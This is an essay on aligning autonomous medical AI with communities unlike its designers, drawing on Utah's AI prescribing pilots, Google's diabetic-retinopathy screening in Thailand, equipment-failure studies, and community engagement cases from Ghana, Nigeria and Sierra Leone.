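# Aligning autonomous medical AI with communities unlike its designers

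## What autonomous medical AI is and whose values it carries

Autonomous medical AI is software that takes clinical actions, such as prescribing a medicine or referring a patient to hospital, without a human approving each case. The more familiar decision support software advises a health worker, who still decides. Companies in rich countries build most of this software, and governments and charities are beginning to use it in places whose illnesses, clinics and customs its designers may know only second-hand. Aligning a medical system with a community means fitting its actions and goals to the people it will treat. Some of that work is medical and some is logistical, but the hardest part concerns values. Every rule for prescribing or referring trades one good against another, such as a lower risk of death against a family's savings, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

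### Five levels of autonomy

Few products can be classed cleanly as either advising or acting. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a five-level scale from A0 to A4. The boundaries that matter most are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A1, the software advises. At A2, it prepares an action that is ready to carry out, such as a filled-in prescription, but a person must first give explicit, informed approval for that patient. At A3, the software acts within set bounds without anyone approving the individual case at the time.

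| Level | Liu and Liu's name | An illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A nurse searches for the national malaria guideline and the software displays it |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A community health worker, a local person with short training who gives basic care, enters a child's symptoms and the software recommends referral |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software drafts an acne prescription, which goes to the pharmacy only after doctors approve it |
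| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software renews a blood-pressure medicine from a fixed list and sends the order itself; a doctor may look at it afterwards |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software runs a patient's diabetes care for months, ordering tests and changing doses as results arrive |

Autonomous medical AI begins at A3. Liu and Liu grade a task and an action within a particular workflow rather than a whole product, so one app can be graded A1 when it comments on a rash and A3 when it renews an inhaler. They treat greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. They acknowledge that whether independent assessors would give the same system the same grade is an open question.

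### How far autonomy has gone: Utah's pilots

Utah is the clearest example of autonomy in practice. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule for one company for up to twelve months, with two possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such agreements, under which the companies Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and Nolla Health diagnoses and treats acne.

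Doctronic came first, in January 2026. A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The chatbot looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either renews it or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. It may not change doses or renew controlled substances. Under the pilot's design, doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the order goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require one. Since each group of medicines advances separately, Doctronic could be at A2 for one group and A3 for another at the same time.

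Practice has lagged behind the design. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to fully automate refills soon. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to figures Doctronic gave the state.

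The evidence on quality is still thin. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state. Among the renewals that physicians have reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. About three months after launch, the regulator, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Agreement with doctors is also a limited measure, because a doctor who reviews the same incomplete information may make the same mistake as the software. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests for safe use. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials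 to show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results.

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce noted in its reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The board's head told reporters that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the regulator and comments on new proposals. Still, even in a rich state with a functioning licensing system, the body with the most obvious claim to a say heard about the project only after it had started.

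In the acne pilot, which Nolla Health launched on 5 October 2026, the software also makes the diagnosis. Adults pay $4.99 a month and photograph their face in different lighting. The software then scores the severity of the acne and picks from eight topical treatments. News outlets immediately disagreed on whether a doctor checks each prescription. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) ran under a headline about prescribing "without direct human oversight", while KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case.

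The regulator's answer is that doctors review every prescription at first and only some of them later. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the stages run as follows:

- In stage 1, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.
- The company can apply for stage 2 once physicians and software agree at least 95% of the time and the software has missed no "hard stop" (a rule that forces it to halt, for pregnancy among other things) across hundreds of cases. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, after the software has sent them.
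- In stage 3 they check a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

KLIF described stage 1, while TechSpot's headline fits the later stages better than the launch. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser put the first stage at 100 patients and the second at about 500; TechSpot gives 400 for the second. On Liu and Liu's scale, the pilot starts at A2 and could move to A3. The standard for advancing varies with the risk. For Legion Health, whose software must hand over any patient with signs of suicidality or mania, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

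These pilots have several safeguards. A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, pharmacists can query an order, and the company must carry malpractice insurance. Acne patients can reach a human doctor by video or phone at any hour for free, and after a severe adverse event, every prescription returns to full review. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service.

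### What is coming to low-resource settings

Much of that machinery is missing in low-resource settings, where staff, equipment, money or transport for health care are scarce. Most of the systems that researchers have tested in such settings, including those in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, stay at A1 and advise a health worker. The gap between A1 and A3 may be narrower there than it looks, because a community health worker with short training and no doctor to phone may have little basis for rejecting the advice. A tool that its makers describe as decision support can then, in effect, determine how most cases are handled.

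Many more health workers will soon have such tools. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, with $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. It starts in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them in African countries by 2028. In September, Bishop (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that the foundation would spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for farmers and teachers as well as health workers. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Bishop that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

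The backers' case is mostly about timing. In a July 2026 speech in Rwanda, covered in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates predicted that AI would normally follow profit into rich countries, and called that "a great injustice". He argued that Africa has the world's most overloaded health workforce, so tools that help health workers make decisions would save many lives there, and that introducing them only after wealthier countries have benefited would widen the health gap. His introduction to the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) gives the example of Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Mwulire, Rwanda. She goes from home to home answering questions such as whether a child with a fever can be treated at home or is in danger, often without the tests, doctors and medicines of a well-equipped clinic.

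This is a serious argument because, if the tools work, delaying them will lead to deaths. But trials would have to show whether they work for Ngendahayo's patients, and it isn't obvious what counts as working. Gates said in the same speech that institutions such as Rwanda's University of Global Health Equity would adapt the tools to local conditions. The two examples allAfrica reports are local languages and local health problems, which concern knowledge the software may lack rather than what patients and their families want from it.

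### Wrong facts, wrong constraints, wrong values

Families bring Ngendahayo children with fevers. In a hypothetical case of this kind, an imported system can fail the child because its facts are wrong. If its designers drew their data mainly from places without malaria, it might classify the fever as a passing virus and recommend rest and fluids.

It can also fail because its designers assumed the wrong constraints. Suppose the software correctly flags a possible blood infection and recommends a blood culture and transfer to hospital that evening. The advice is medically correct, but nobody can follow it because the health post has no laboratory and the road is flooded until the weekend.

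Now suppose the software is right about the local diseases and takes account of the road. It estimates the risk of serious illness at a few per cent and recommends the journey. Going would use up the money the family had set aside for seed, and the mother would have to leave two other children behind. The grandmother makes such decisions in this household, and nobody has consulted her. The family may conclude that the risk does not justify the trip. They may also feel that the question should never have gone to the mother alone. In this case, the software's values about what counts as good care and who decides are wrong for the place.

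Only this last mismatch is a disagreement about goals. Better data on local disease can correct the system's facts, and an accurate inventory of the clinic and the roads can correct its assumptions about constraints. A more accurate estimate of the child's risk is useful, but it does not determine how much risk is worth accepting to keep a season's seed. A system could diagnose perfectly and still recommend something the family would reject even if they fully understood it.

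In practice the three overlap. A family that refuses hospital because "people die there" may be making a factual claim, and the claim may be correct. One rough check is whether the disagreement would remain if both sides agreed on all the facts. If it would, it is about values.

Designers and regulators often settle such matters without noticing. In slides on Doctronic's early data, the State of Utah noted that the system was generally overcautious, "which is good". That is a reasonable view in Utah, where an unnecessary escalation means a conversation with a telehealth doctor. Where it means a day's walk and a day's lost wages, the same caution does real damage, and somebody ought to find out how much of it people want. The agreement rates in the pilots rest on a similar assumption, because they compare the software with Utah-licensed physicians, whose judgments reflect their sense of acceptable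 risk as well as their medical knowledge. Many of the newer tools also use large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, and these have measurable leanings of their own.

### The four principles, and an objection to them

Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for such conflicts, the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Respect for autonomy means letting people make informed choices about their own care (here "autonomy" refers to the patient's self-government, not the software's). Beneficence means acting for the patient's good, nonmaleficence means not causing harm, and justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. No principle outranks the others in advance, and each is binding unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular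 case. Two people can therefore accept all four and still disagree about the feverish child, because one gives more weight to the benefit of the hospital and the other to the harm the journey would do to the household.

Critics have long objected that the usual reading of these principles favours the individual over the family and the community. On that reading, the patient hears her own diagnosis, gives her own consent and may keep both from her relatives. The philosopher Ruiping Fan argued in 1997 that East Asian medical ethics makes the family the proper decision-maker, and that this is a different principle from the Western one, not a variant of it. Writers who draw on the southern African idea of ubuntu, that a person is a person through other people, make the related objection that textbooks describe people as choosing in isolation, which is a poor description of how they live.

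Defenders of the four principles reply that the principles already leave room for this, since a woman who wants her brothers to decide exercises her autonomy by handing the decision to them. This is a good reply if somebody has asked her and she could safely have said no. But it does not answer Fan, because it still treats the family's authority as something the individual grants and can take back. The family-centred view also has a problem, because "the family" often means its senior members, and a young wife may have no safe way to disagree with them. The dispute is about whether the family's authority depends on the patient's consent, and medical evidence cannot settle that.

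Designers of medical software still have to choose between these views. Sending test results to the patient's own phone follows the individualist view, while routing them through the head of the household follows the other. Nolla's service enrols adults individually, and each answers for herself, which suits acne treatment in Utah well enough. A designer who used the same arrangement in a village where several relatives share one phone would be deciding who may know about a patient's care and who may make choices about it, whether or not anyone had discussed it.

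## Checking that the tool suits the place before installing it

Wrong assumptions about a clinic are easier to correct than wrong values because assessors can check them in person, so a site visit is the natural first task. The assessors watch how staff give care now and list everything the tool depends on, such as suitable lighting, a network connection, staff time and somewhere to send the patients it flags. Then they test each item in the clinic, with the people and equipment that will be there after the project team leaves.

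Watching staff work matters because they often describe the job as the rules say they should do it. *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999) describes a British hospital whose nurses told system designers that they wrote care plans. They mostly didn't, because plans took time and most nursing didn't need them. The designers built care planning into the software, so the nurses had to write plans to make it work, and the job took longer than before.

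*Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews with 21 people who build or study health AI in poorer countries. Several said that models that do well in controlled tests can perform poorly in a clinic, and one described a model that was 99% accurate but had little practical use.

### Google's eye-screening AI in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Half of the specialists work in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that the health ministry set up a national screening programme in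 2013 with a target of 60% of patients, but the programme had reached fewer than half in every year since.

In the clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an eye doctor elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and typically got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message and usually waited days for a reply. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the whole process could take up to ten weeks. Google's software was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes.

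The software did very well on stored images from the Thai programme. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran it on 25,326 photographs and compared it with the programme's own graders. It caught 97% of the images that showed disease serious enough to refer (its sensitivity), against 74% for the graders, and correctly cleared 96% of the others (its specificity), against 98%. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of both, because specialists had re-examined mainly the images on which the software and the graders disagreed. After a correction for this, sensitivity fell to 86% for the software and 61% for the graders.

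The more important weakness was that the team excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 images, about 15%, because the software, the grader or both could not grade them. The researchers acknowledged that this might have inflated the results. Unreadable images turned out to be a large part of the trouble in the clinics.

Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited eleven clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months to interview nurses and watch them use the software. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in unsuitable lighting. Retinal photographs come out best in a darkened room, where the pupils widen.

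The network also caused delays because the software ran on remote servers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload and that the connection sometimes failed. At two images per patient, those upload times would still allow 20 to 30 patients an hour, but one nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours, with people waiting since 6 a.m.

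Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Those who had no car, or who would lose pay for a day off, could easily be worse off than under the old system, where the nurse sent the photograph away and the patient went home. Nurses were especially frustrated when they thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

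The evidence that the quality threshold was too strict is weak. In the 2019 study, specialists reviewed a sample of images on which the software and a Thai grader disagreed about readability, and they sided with the software 71% of the time. Strictness also has a purpose, because a blurred photograph can hide disease. The bigger mistake was the rule that every patient with an unreadable photograph had to travel elsewhere.

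The team changed that rule. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review unreadable images alongside the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel. This required no change to the model. The team also began holding design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists at future sites.

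*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports on live screening of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. It caught 91% of cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who read the same images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. Enrolment ended in March 2020, a month before Beede described the new rule, so the study does not test how the repair worked in later use.

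It also shows that the clinic problems were real and uneven. Nearly a third of patients (31.5%) were referred, whether for retinal disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39%, presumably because conditions varied between sites. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) argued that benefits such as more patients following up on referrals were "implied but unproven", and that patients referred by the software might not be able to get specialist care.

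Google nevertheless began licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand in October 2024 (HIT Consultant, 2024). Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* names them as Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra, which still had to obtain local regulatory approval. They aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients. About 1 million of those are for Thailand, according to Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*. By then the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. That is substantial use, but the count doesn't show how many patients got a readable result or how many of those who needed treatment received it.

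A clinic also cannot assume that another company's product will perform like Google's. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation in England that ran eight commercial systems on the same 201,438 screening visits. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy.

### Illustrative example: a 20% rejection rate

Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening and the software cannot give a result for 20% of them. The clinic tells those 200 to go elsewhere. If half of them cannot, 100 people go unscreened and the programme reaches 900. In general, the number screened is

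N × (1 − r × (1 − b)),

where N is the number who come, r is the share of patients without a result and b is the share of those patients who manage a second visit.

The Thai figure of a fifth was the share of images that were bad, and each patient has two eyes. If one bad image is enough to send a patient away, and bad images occur independently, then 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of patients are affected. Bad images probably cluster in the same patients, so the true share is probably between 20% and 36%.

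| Share of rejected patients who manage a second visit | Screened, if 20% of patients are rejected | Screened, if 36% are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 960 | 928 |
| 50% | 900 | 820 |
| 20% | 840 | 712 |

Suppose that 12% of patients have disease that needs referral, roughly the share of images with such disease in the 2019 study. If 100 people go unscreened, about 12 of them would have it. Of the 800 patients whose images the software can read, 96 would have it, and the software would miss about 3 of them at its headline sensitivity of 97%, or 13 at the corrected 86%. Patients who don't come back could therefore account for about as many missed cases as misread images do, or about four times as many, and a laboratory accuracy figure covers only the misread images. The people who don't come back are also likely to be the poorer patients and those who live furthest away.

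The Thai fix could reduce the number of patients who go unscreened. If a specialist can settle half of the 200 cases from the photograph and the records, only 100 patients need to travel and, by the same arithmetic, 50 go unscreened.

### Why donated hospital equipment stops working

Hospitals in poorer countries have for decades used machines designed for other places. *Effectiveness of medical equipment donations to improve health systems* (Perry and Malkin, 2011) examined inventories from 1986 to 2010 covering 112,040 pieces of medical equipment in sixteen countries. In developing countries, an average of 38.3% was out of service. Imperial College London's *Donated medical equipment inappropriate for developing countries, report shows* puts the figure for high-income countries at less than 1%.

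The estimate comes from Perry and Malkin's inventories of hospital equipment in general, whoever had paid for it, but people often repeat it as though it covered only donations. The National Academy of Medicine's *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries*, for example, says that about 40% of donated equipment is out of service. A newer count is somewhat better. *The availability and functionality of medical equipment* reports that 25.3% of 2,259 devices in eight Ethiopian hospitals did not work in June 2023, with individual hospitals ranging from 13% to 43%.

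*Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* (2026), drawing on earlier work, gives a much bleaker figure for donations alone, with only 10% to 30% of donated equipment ever becoming operational. This is hard to compare with figures based on hospital inventories, which may leave out machines that nobody ever unpacked.

The usual explanation is a lack of spare parts and highly trained technicians. Malkin and Keane (2010), in *Evidence-based approach to the maintenance of laboratory and medical equipment*, tested it by having engineers and engineering students try to repair 2,529 broken devices from 60 hospitals in eleven countries, using only materials they could get locally. They got 72% working again. The causes are worth separating, because each has a different remedy:

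- Missing imported parts can explain at most 28% of the failures in this sample, and probably fewer, since some of those machines may have been beyond repair for other reasons.
- Power supply faults made up 14% of the well-documented repairs. This may understate the role of electricity, because unstable voltage can damage other components too.
- Poor installation or a lack of user training made up 25%, the largest single group. Most of the remainder needed basic electrical, mechanical or plumbing work.

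Spare parts are still a serious problem for some devices. In *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa*, Wainaina, Bohne and colleagues (2026) studied the repair workshops of hospitals in a newborn-care programme in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. Between 2020–2021 and 2023, the median hospital's share of the listed tools rose from 13.5% to 62.2%, but its share of the listed spare parts rose only from 1.8% to 14.9%. Perhaps the engineers in the earlier study could improvise a switch or a hose, whereas a breathing machine for newborns needs a particular component. Having a technician on site also makes a difference. *Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment* found that hospitals in rural Nepal with an equipment technician had fewer broken devices than government hospitals without one, although some respondents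 may have given favourable answers to keep the programme going.

Medical AI likewise depends on a camera or phone that somebody can replace, a power supply and connection that last through the working day, and a user who knows what to do when no result appears. Paying for new cameras will not help a nurse who hasn't been trained to use them.

### The design-reality gap as a checklist

Richard Heeks, a researcher at the University of Manchester, developed the best-known account of why such projects fail. In their 1999 paper, Heeks and colleagues argued that the risk of failure grows with the gap between what designers assume and what is true where people use the system. Heeks later called this gap the "design-reality gap". In one of the paper's examples, the designers of an aid-funded health information system in the Philippines assumed skilled programmers, skilled project managers, sound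 infrastructure and a need for the kinds of reports an American health organisation uses. The country had none of these, and the system failed.

Some gaps between a system and its surroundings are worth keeping, because a system that matched its surroundings exactly would change nothing. In Thailand, faster results were a change that everybody wanted, while the unsuitable lighting and slow uploads only got in the way.

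The theory is better at organising questions than at predicting outcomes. Someone who looks for a gap after a project has failed will almost always find one, and Heeks's later paper *Health information systems* found that the evidence on rates of success and failure was weak. But the theory does identify seven areas to examine, and each can be turned into something to measure before installation.

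| Area | What the tool may assume | How to test it on site |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Readable photographs; records that staff can find | Run 100 consecutive patients through the tool in the usual room and count those who leave without a result |
| Technology | Steady power, a fast connection, the right camera or phone | Log power cuts and upload times for a full week, then disconnect the network and see what staff can still do |
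| Processes | A few spare minutes per patient; a result before the patient goes home | Time whole visits with and without the tool, including the busiest morning |
| Objectives and values | Staff and managers want what the tool is for | Ask them what they would gain and lose, and note every time somebody works around it |
| Staffing and skills | A trained user on every shift; somebody who can fix faults | Have the least experienced worker use it unaided, and ask who covers when the trained nurse is on leave |
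| Management and structures | A specialist who replies; a hospital that accepts referrals | Call the hospital, count its free appointments and follow ten referred patients to see how many get care |
| Other resources | Money for licences, data, repairs and patients' fares | Add up three years of costs, get a name for who pays after the grant ends, and ask patients what the trip costs them |

It helps to write each assumption as a number and to agree with the supplier, before the visit, on what result would stop the installation. Otherwise a team that has already paid for the software will tend to find reasons to accept whatever result it gets. When an assumption fails, the team can change the clinic, for example by darkening the room where nurses take the photographs, or change the design, as Google's researchers did with their referral rule. Heeks and colleagues also suggest "freezing" an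 area, which means designing the project to leave that part of the work as it is.

A screening project should normally not go ahead if patients can't get follow-up care. The Wilson and Jungner criteria, a standard set of conditions for screening programmes, require facilities for diagnosis and treatment to be in place before screening starts. If a tool finds eye disease where nobody can treat it, patients learn they have it but benefit little.

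Passing the check once is not enough. Heeks and colleagues describe systems that succeed in a pilot and fail everywhere else, and others that work for a year or so and then stop. Babyl, a digital health service in Rwanda, is a later example of a service that collapsed. Rejection rates in Thailand varied widely, which is a good reason to repeat the measurements at every clinic.

The check also matters more as software becomes more autonomous. The Thai nurses could retake a photograph or tell a patient that they thought the eye looked healthy. Staff often compensate for a poorly suited tool in this way without reporting the problem. When the software is more autonomous, fewer people can do this, and a team that tested the tool with a nurse's help may have measured her skill along with the software's performance.

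### What a site check cannot show

A tool can pass all of these tests and still fail the people it is for. Masiero's *The Origins of Failure* examines well-implemented systems that seem to match their users' view of reality but still disappoint key stakeholders. Heeks's list includes objectives and values, but an assessor who spends a week in a clinic will mostly learn those of the staff. In Thailand, for example, Beede and colleagues interviewed nurses. Beede told MIT Technology Review that patients didn't much mind whether a person or an AI read their images and cared more about what the experience would be like. That does not establish how many journeys they would accept for a given chance of saving their sight. A site check also cannot establish that patients end up healthier, which takes trials, such as those of language models in Kenya and elsewhere.

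One question that remains open is which patients to refer. The 2019 study counted moderate retinopathy as serious enough to refer, though Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues note that some of these patients need regular monitoring by an eye doctor but no treatment yet. They add that a programme with few specialists might refer only more severe cases.

A farmer with moderate disease might live 100 km from the hospital. The clinic has a darkened room and a fast connection, the hospital has a free appointment, and a bus goes there. The software applies its rule correctly and refers him for visits that will continue for years. An assessor could complete the checklist without learning whether the farmer thinks each visit is worth a day's pay, or who in his family would decide.

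## Working out who can speak for the community

A project has to ask a farmer how he weighs a day's pay against his sight, but in many rural places strangers cannot start asking until someone with standing lets them in. That person often holds traditional authority, which chiefs, elders, religious leaders and healers have by custom rather than through state office. The leader's agreement gives the project community permission to operate among a group of people, and a project that skips this step may find a whole region closed to it. Community permission does not replace individual consent, which is each person's informed and voluntary agreement to their own care or to the use of their data. Projects that treat the leader's permission as consent can end up forcing care on people.

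### Entering through the chiefs in northern Ghana

The Navrongo Health Research Centre has worked in the Kassena-Nankana districts of northern Ghana since 1989. Tindana, Singh and colleagues (2007), in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, describe two distinctive parts of its routine. One is "community entry", which means meeting the leaders before any activity begins, and the other is the "durbar", a public gathering of chiefs, elders and residents. Agongo, Debpuur and colleagues (2021), in *Community engagement and feedback of results in the H3Africa AWI-Gen project*, set out how the centre followed the routine in 2014 and 2015 for a study of genes, obesity and heart disease:

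1. The team obtained approval from two ethics committees in Ghana and one in South Africa, and consulted the managers of the district hospital.
2. It met each of the area's ten paramount chiefs with their elders. Three staff members from the districts explained the study in the local language, took questions and asked permission to approach residents. All ten chiefs agreed.
3. It held about 20 durbars, with 50 to 100 people at each, and split some large communities so that it could meet groups such as women separately.
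4. Field supervisors visited the homes of people whom the team had selected at random, explained how it had chosen them and told them that they could refuse.
5. When people arrived at the study centre, staff explained everything again to each group. They showed the blood tubes, because residents worried about how much blood researchers take.
6. Each person who was still willing went into a private room to give individual consent, with a signature or thumbprint in front of a witness.

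All this, including recruitment, took from September 2014 to October 2015, and 2,016 adults joined the main part of the study. Funerals and bad weather forced postponements, and staff often visited a community several times before a durbar took place. Agongo and colleagues advise researchers to include these costs in their funding applications. A company that has promised investors a launch date may find such delays hard to accept.

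At the meetings, the researchers also learned that some leaders were worried about pesticides on vegetables. This was outside the study's scope, so the leaders recommended that the team raise it with the relevant bodies. In *Seeking consent to genetic and genomic research in a rural Ghanaian setting* (Tindana, Bull and colleagues, 2012), a fieldworker on an earlier malaria genetics study at the same centre said that chiefs would laugh at the staff's attempts to translate scientific terms and then try to supply the right word. A team that has to explain a computer's estimate of risk will need the same help with translation.

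There are reasons to be cautious about copying Navrongo. Since all ten chiefs said yes, the study cannot show how the team would have treated a refusal. The centre also had a record that few newcomers can match. Residents still call it "VAST", after the vitamin A trial that started it, and people in its clinical trials usually get free health care. Some mothers in the malaria study thought taking part was so beneficial that they could hardly say no.

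Custom may also require a gift. In southern Ghana, according to *Community-based participatory research in rural African contexts*, visitors may bring a chief two to four bottles of liquor. That is ordinary courtesy, but a team should record what it gives, because a much larger gift could act as a bribe. Tindana, Singh and their co-authors acknowledged in 2007 that there was little evidence on how well community engagement works in international research.

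### The polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria

In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician in Kano who headed the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, called for a halt to oral polio vaccination. He claimed to have evidence that the vaccine contained anti-fertility substances, and rumours also linked it to HIV. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) reports that five northern states suspended vaccination. Four resumed within a few months, but Kano did not for about a year. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) reports that three states took part and that the boycott lasted 11 months.

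Nigeria had 202 polio cases in 2002 and 1,143 in 2006. Nigerian strains spread across Africa and beyond, and responding to the outbreaks cost the global eradication programme more than $500 million. The boycott probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the 2006 figure came two years after Kano resumed vaccination and routine services were already very weak. Only 4% of children in northern Nigeria were fully immunised in 2003.

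Writers on the boycott disagree more about how much each cause mattered than about what the causes were. Many people in Kano distrusted Western medicine after a 1996 drug trial there in which children died. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq made an American plot against Muslims seem plausible. Parents wondered why strangers brought free polio drops to the door when the local clinic had no basic medicines. Kano's new governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, belonged to a party opposed to the president's. One World Health Organization (WHO) official told Ghinai and colleagues that vaccination had become a pawn in a fight over federal money.

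The programme had also offended the north's traditional rulers, the emirs. It worked from the top down through the federal government, and the Emir of Kazaure complained that this was not "the African way of doing things".

A later episode in Kenya suggests that leaders cannot produce a boycott by themselves. Catholic bishops there called for one in 2015, also claiming that the polio vaccine contained anti-fertility agents, but the boycott failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops* attributes the difference to conditions in northern Nigeria, including low use of modern health services and existing suspicion of Western medicine.

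Ending the boycott took direct approaches to the people the objectors followed, as well as evidence the objectors could check. The federal government first set up a committee to test the vaccine but left out Ahmed's council, which rejected the results. Nigerian delegations then went to South Africa, India and Indonesia to see the vaccine tested. This did not fully settle the dispute, because Haruna Kaita, the pharmacy professor who led the team in India, reported traces of oestrogen. The eradication programme dismissed the traces as medically irrelevant.

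In March 2004 the Sultan of Sokoto, the north's highest traditional and spiritual leader, declared the vaccine safe, and he later led vaccination drives. WHO normally dealt only with the federal government, but its polio representative, David Heymann, contacted Governor Shekarau directly. Shekarau eventually had his daughter vaccinated in public, and Kano switched to a supplier in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country.

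The developers of a medical AI system could offer something similar before launch by letting leaders choose a clinician they trust to try the software on local cases and report back. Who speaks to the community also matters after launch. *Characteristics of persons refusing oral polio vaccine during the immunization plus days* reports that in Sokoto in 2011, traditional leaders persuaded heads of household who had earlier refused the vaccine to accept it. But *The Final Push for Polio Eradication* warns that when leaders receive more and more programme money, people begin to see them as agents of a government they distrust.

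### Burials in the Ebola epidemic

In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, a burial custom was spreading the disease. Families in Sierra Leone traditionally wash and dress their dead, and the body of someone who has died of Ebola is highly infectious. Sierra Leone had more than 14,000 suspected and confirmed cases, according to *Engaging religious leaders to promote safe burial practices*. *Misconceptions and Rumors about Ebola Virus Disease in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that investigators linked 85 confirmed cases to one funeral in Guinea, that of a well-known midwife's assistant.

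From August 2014, trained teams had to carry out every burial in Sierra Leone, whether or not the dead person had tested positive for Ebola. *Rural populations exposed to Ebola Virus Disease respond positively* describes how they sprayed the body with chlorine, put it in a bag and buried it with minimal ceremony, at first without the family. Some teams in the region buried people before telling their relatives. According to *The impact of traditional and religious practices on the spread of Ebola*, some families then stopped reporting deaths. Since relatives who hide a death are likely to bury the body themselves, harsh rules could cause some of the infections they were meant to prevent.

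The burial rules softened that autumn, though the ban on touching the body stayed. On 18 October, 149 of the country's 150 paramount chiefs met with other traditional leaders and agreed that they needed to help people accept safe burials, according to *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*. Burial teams started to shroud Muslims, use coffins that families supplied, and dress the dead in clothes the family had chosen. An imam or minister could pray with relatives at a safe distance, and the grave was close to home where possible.

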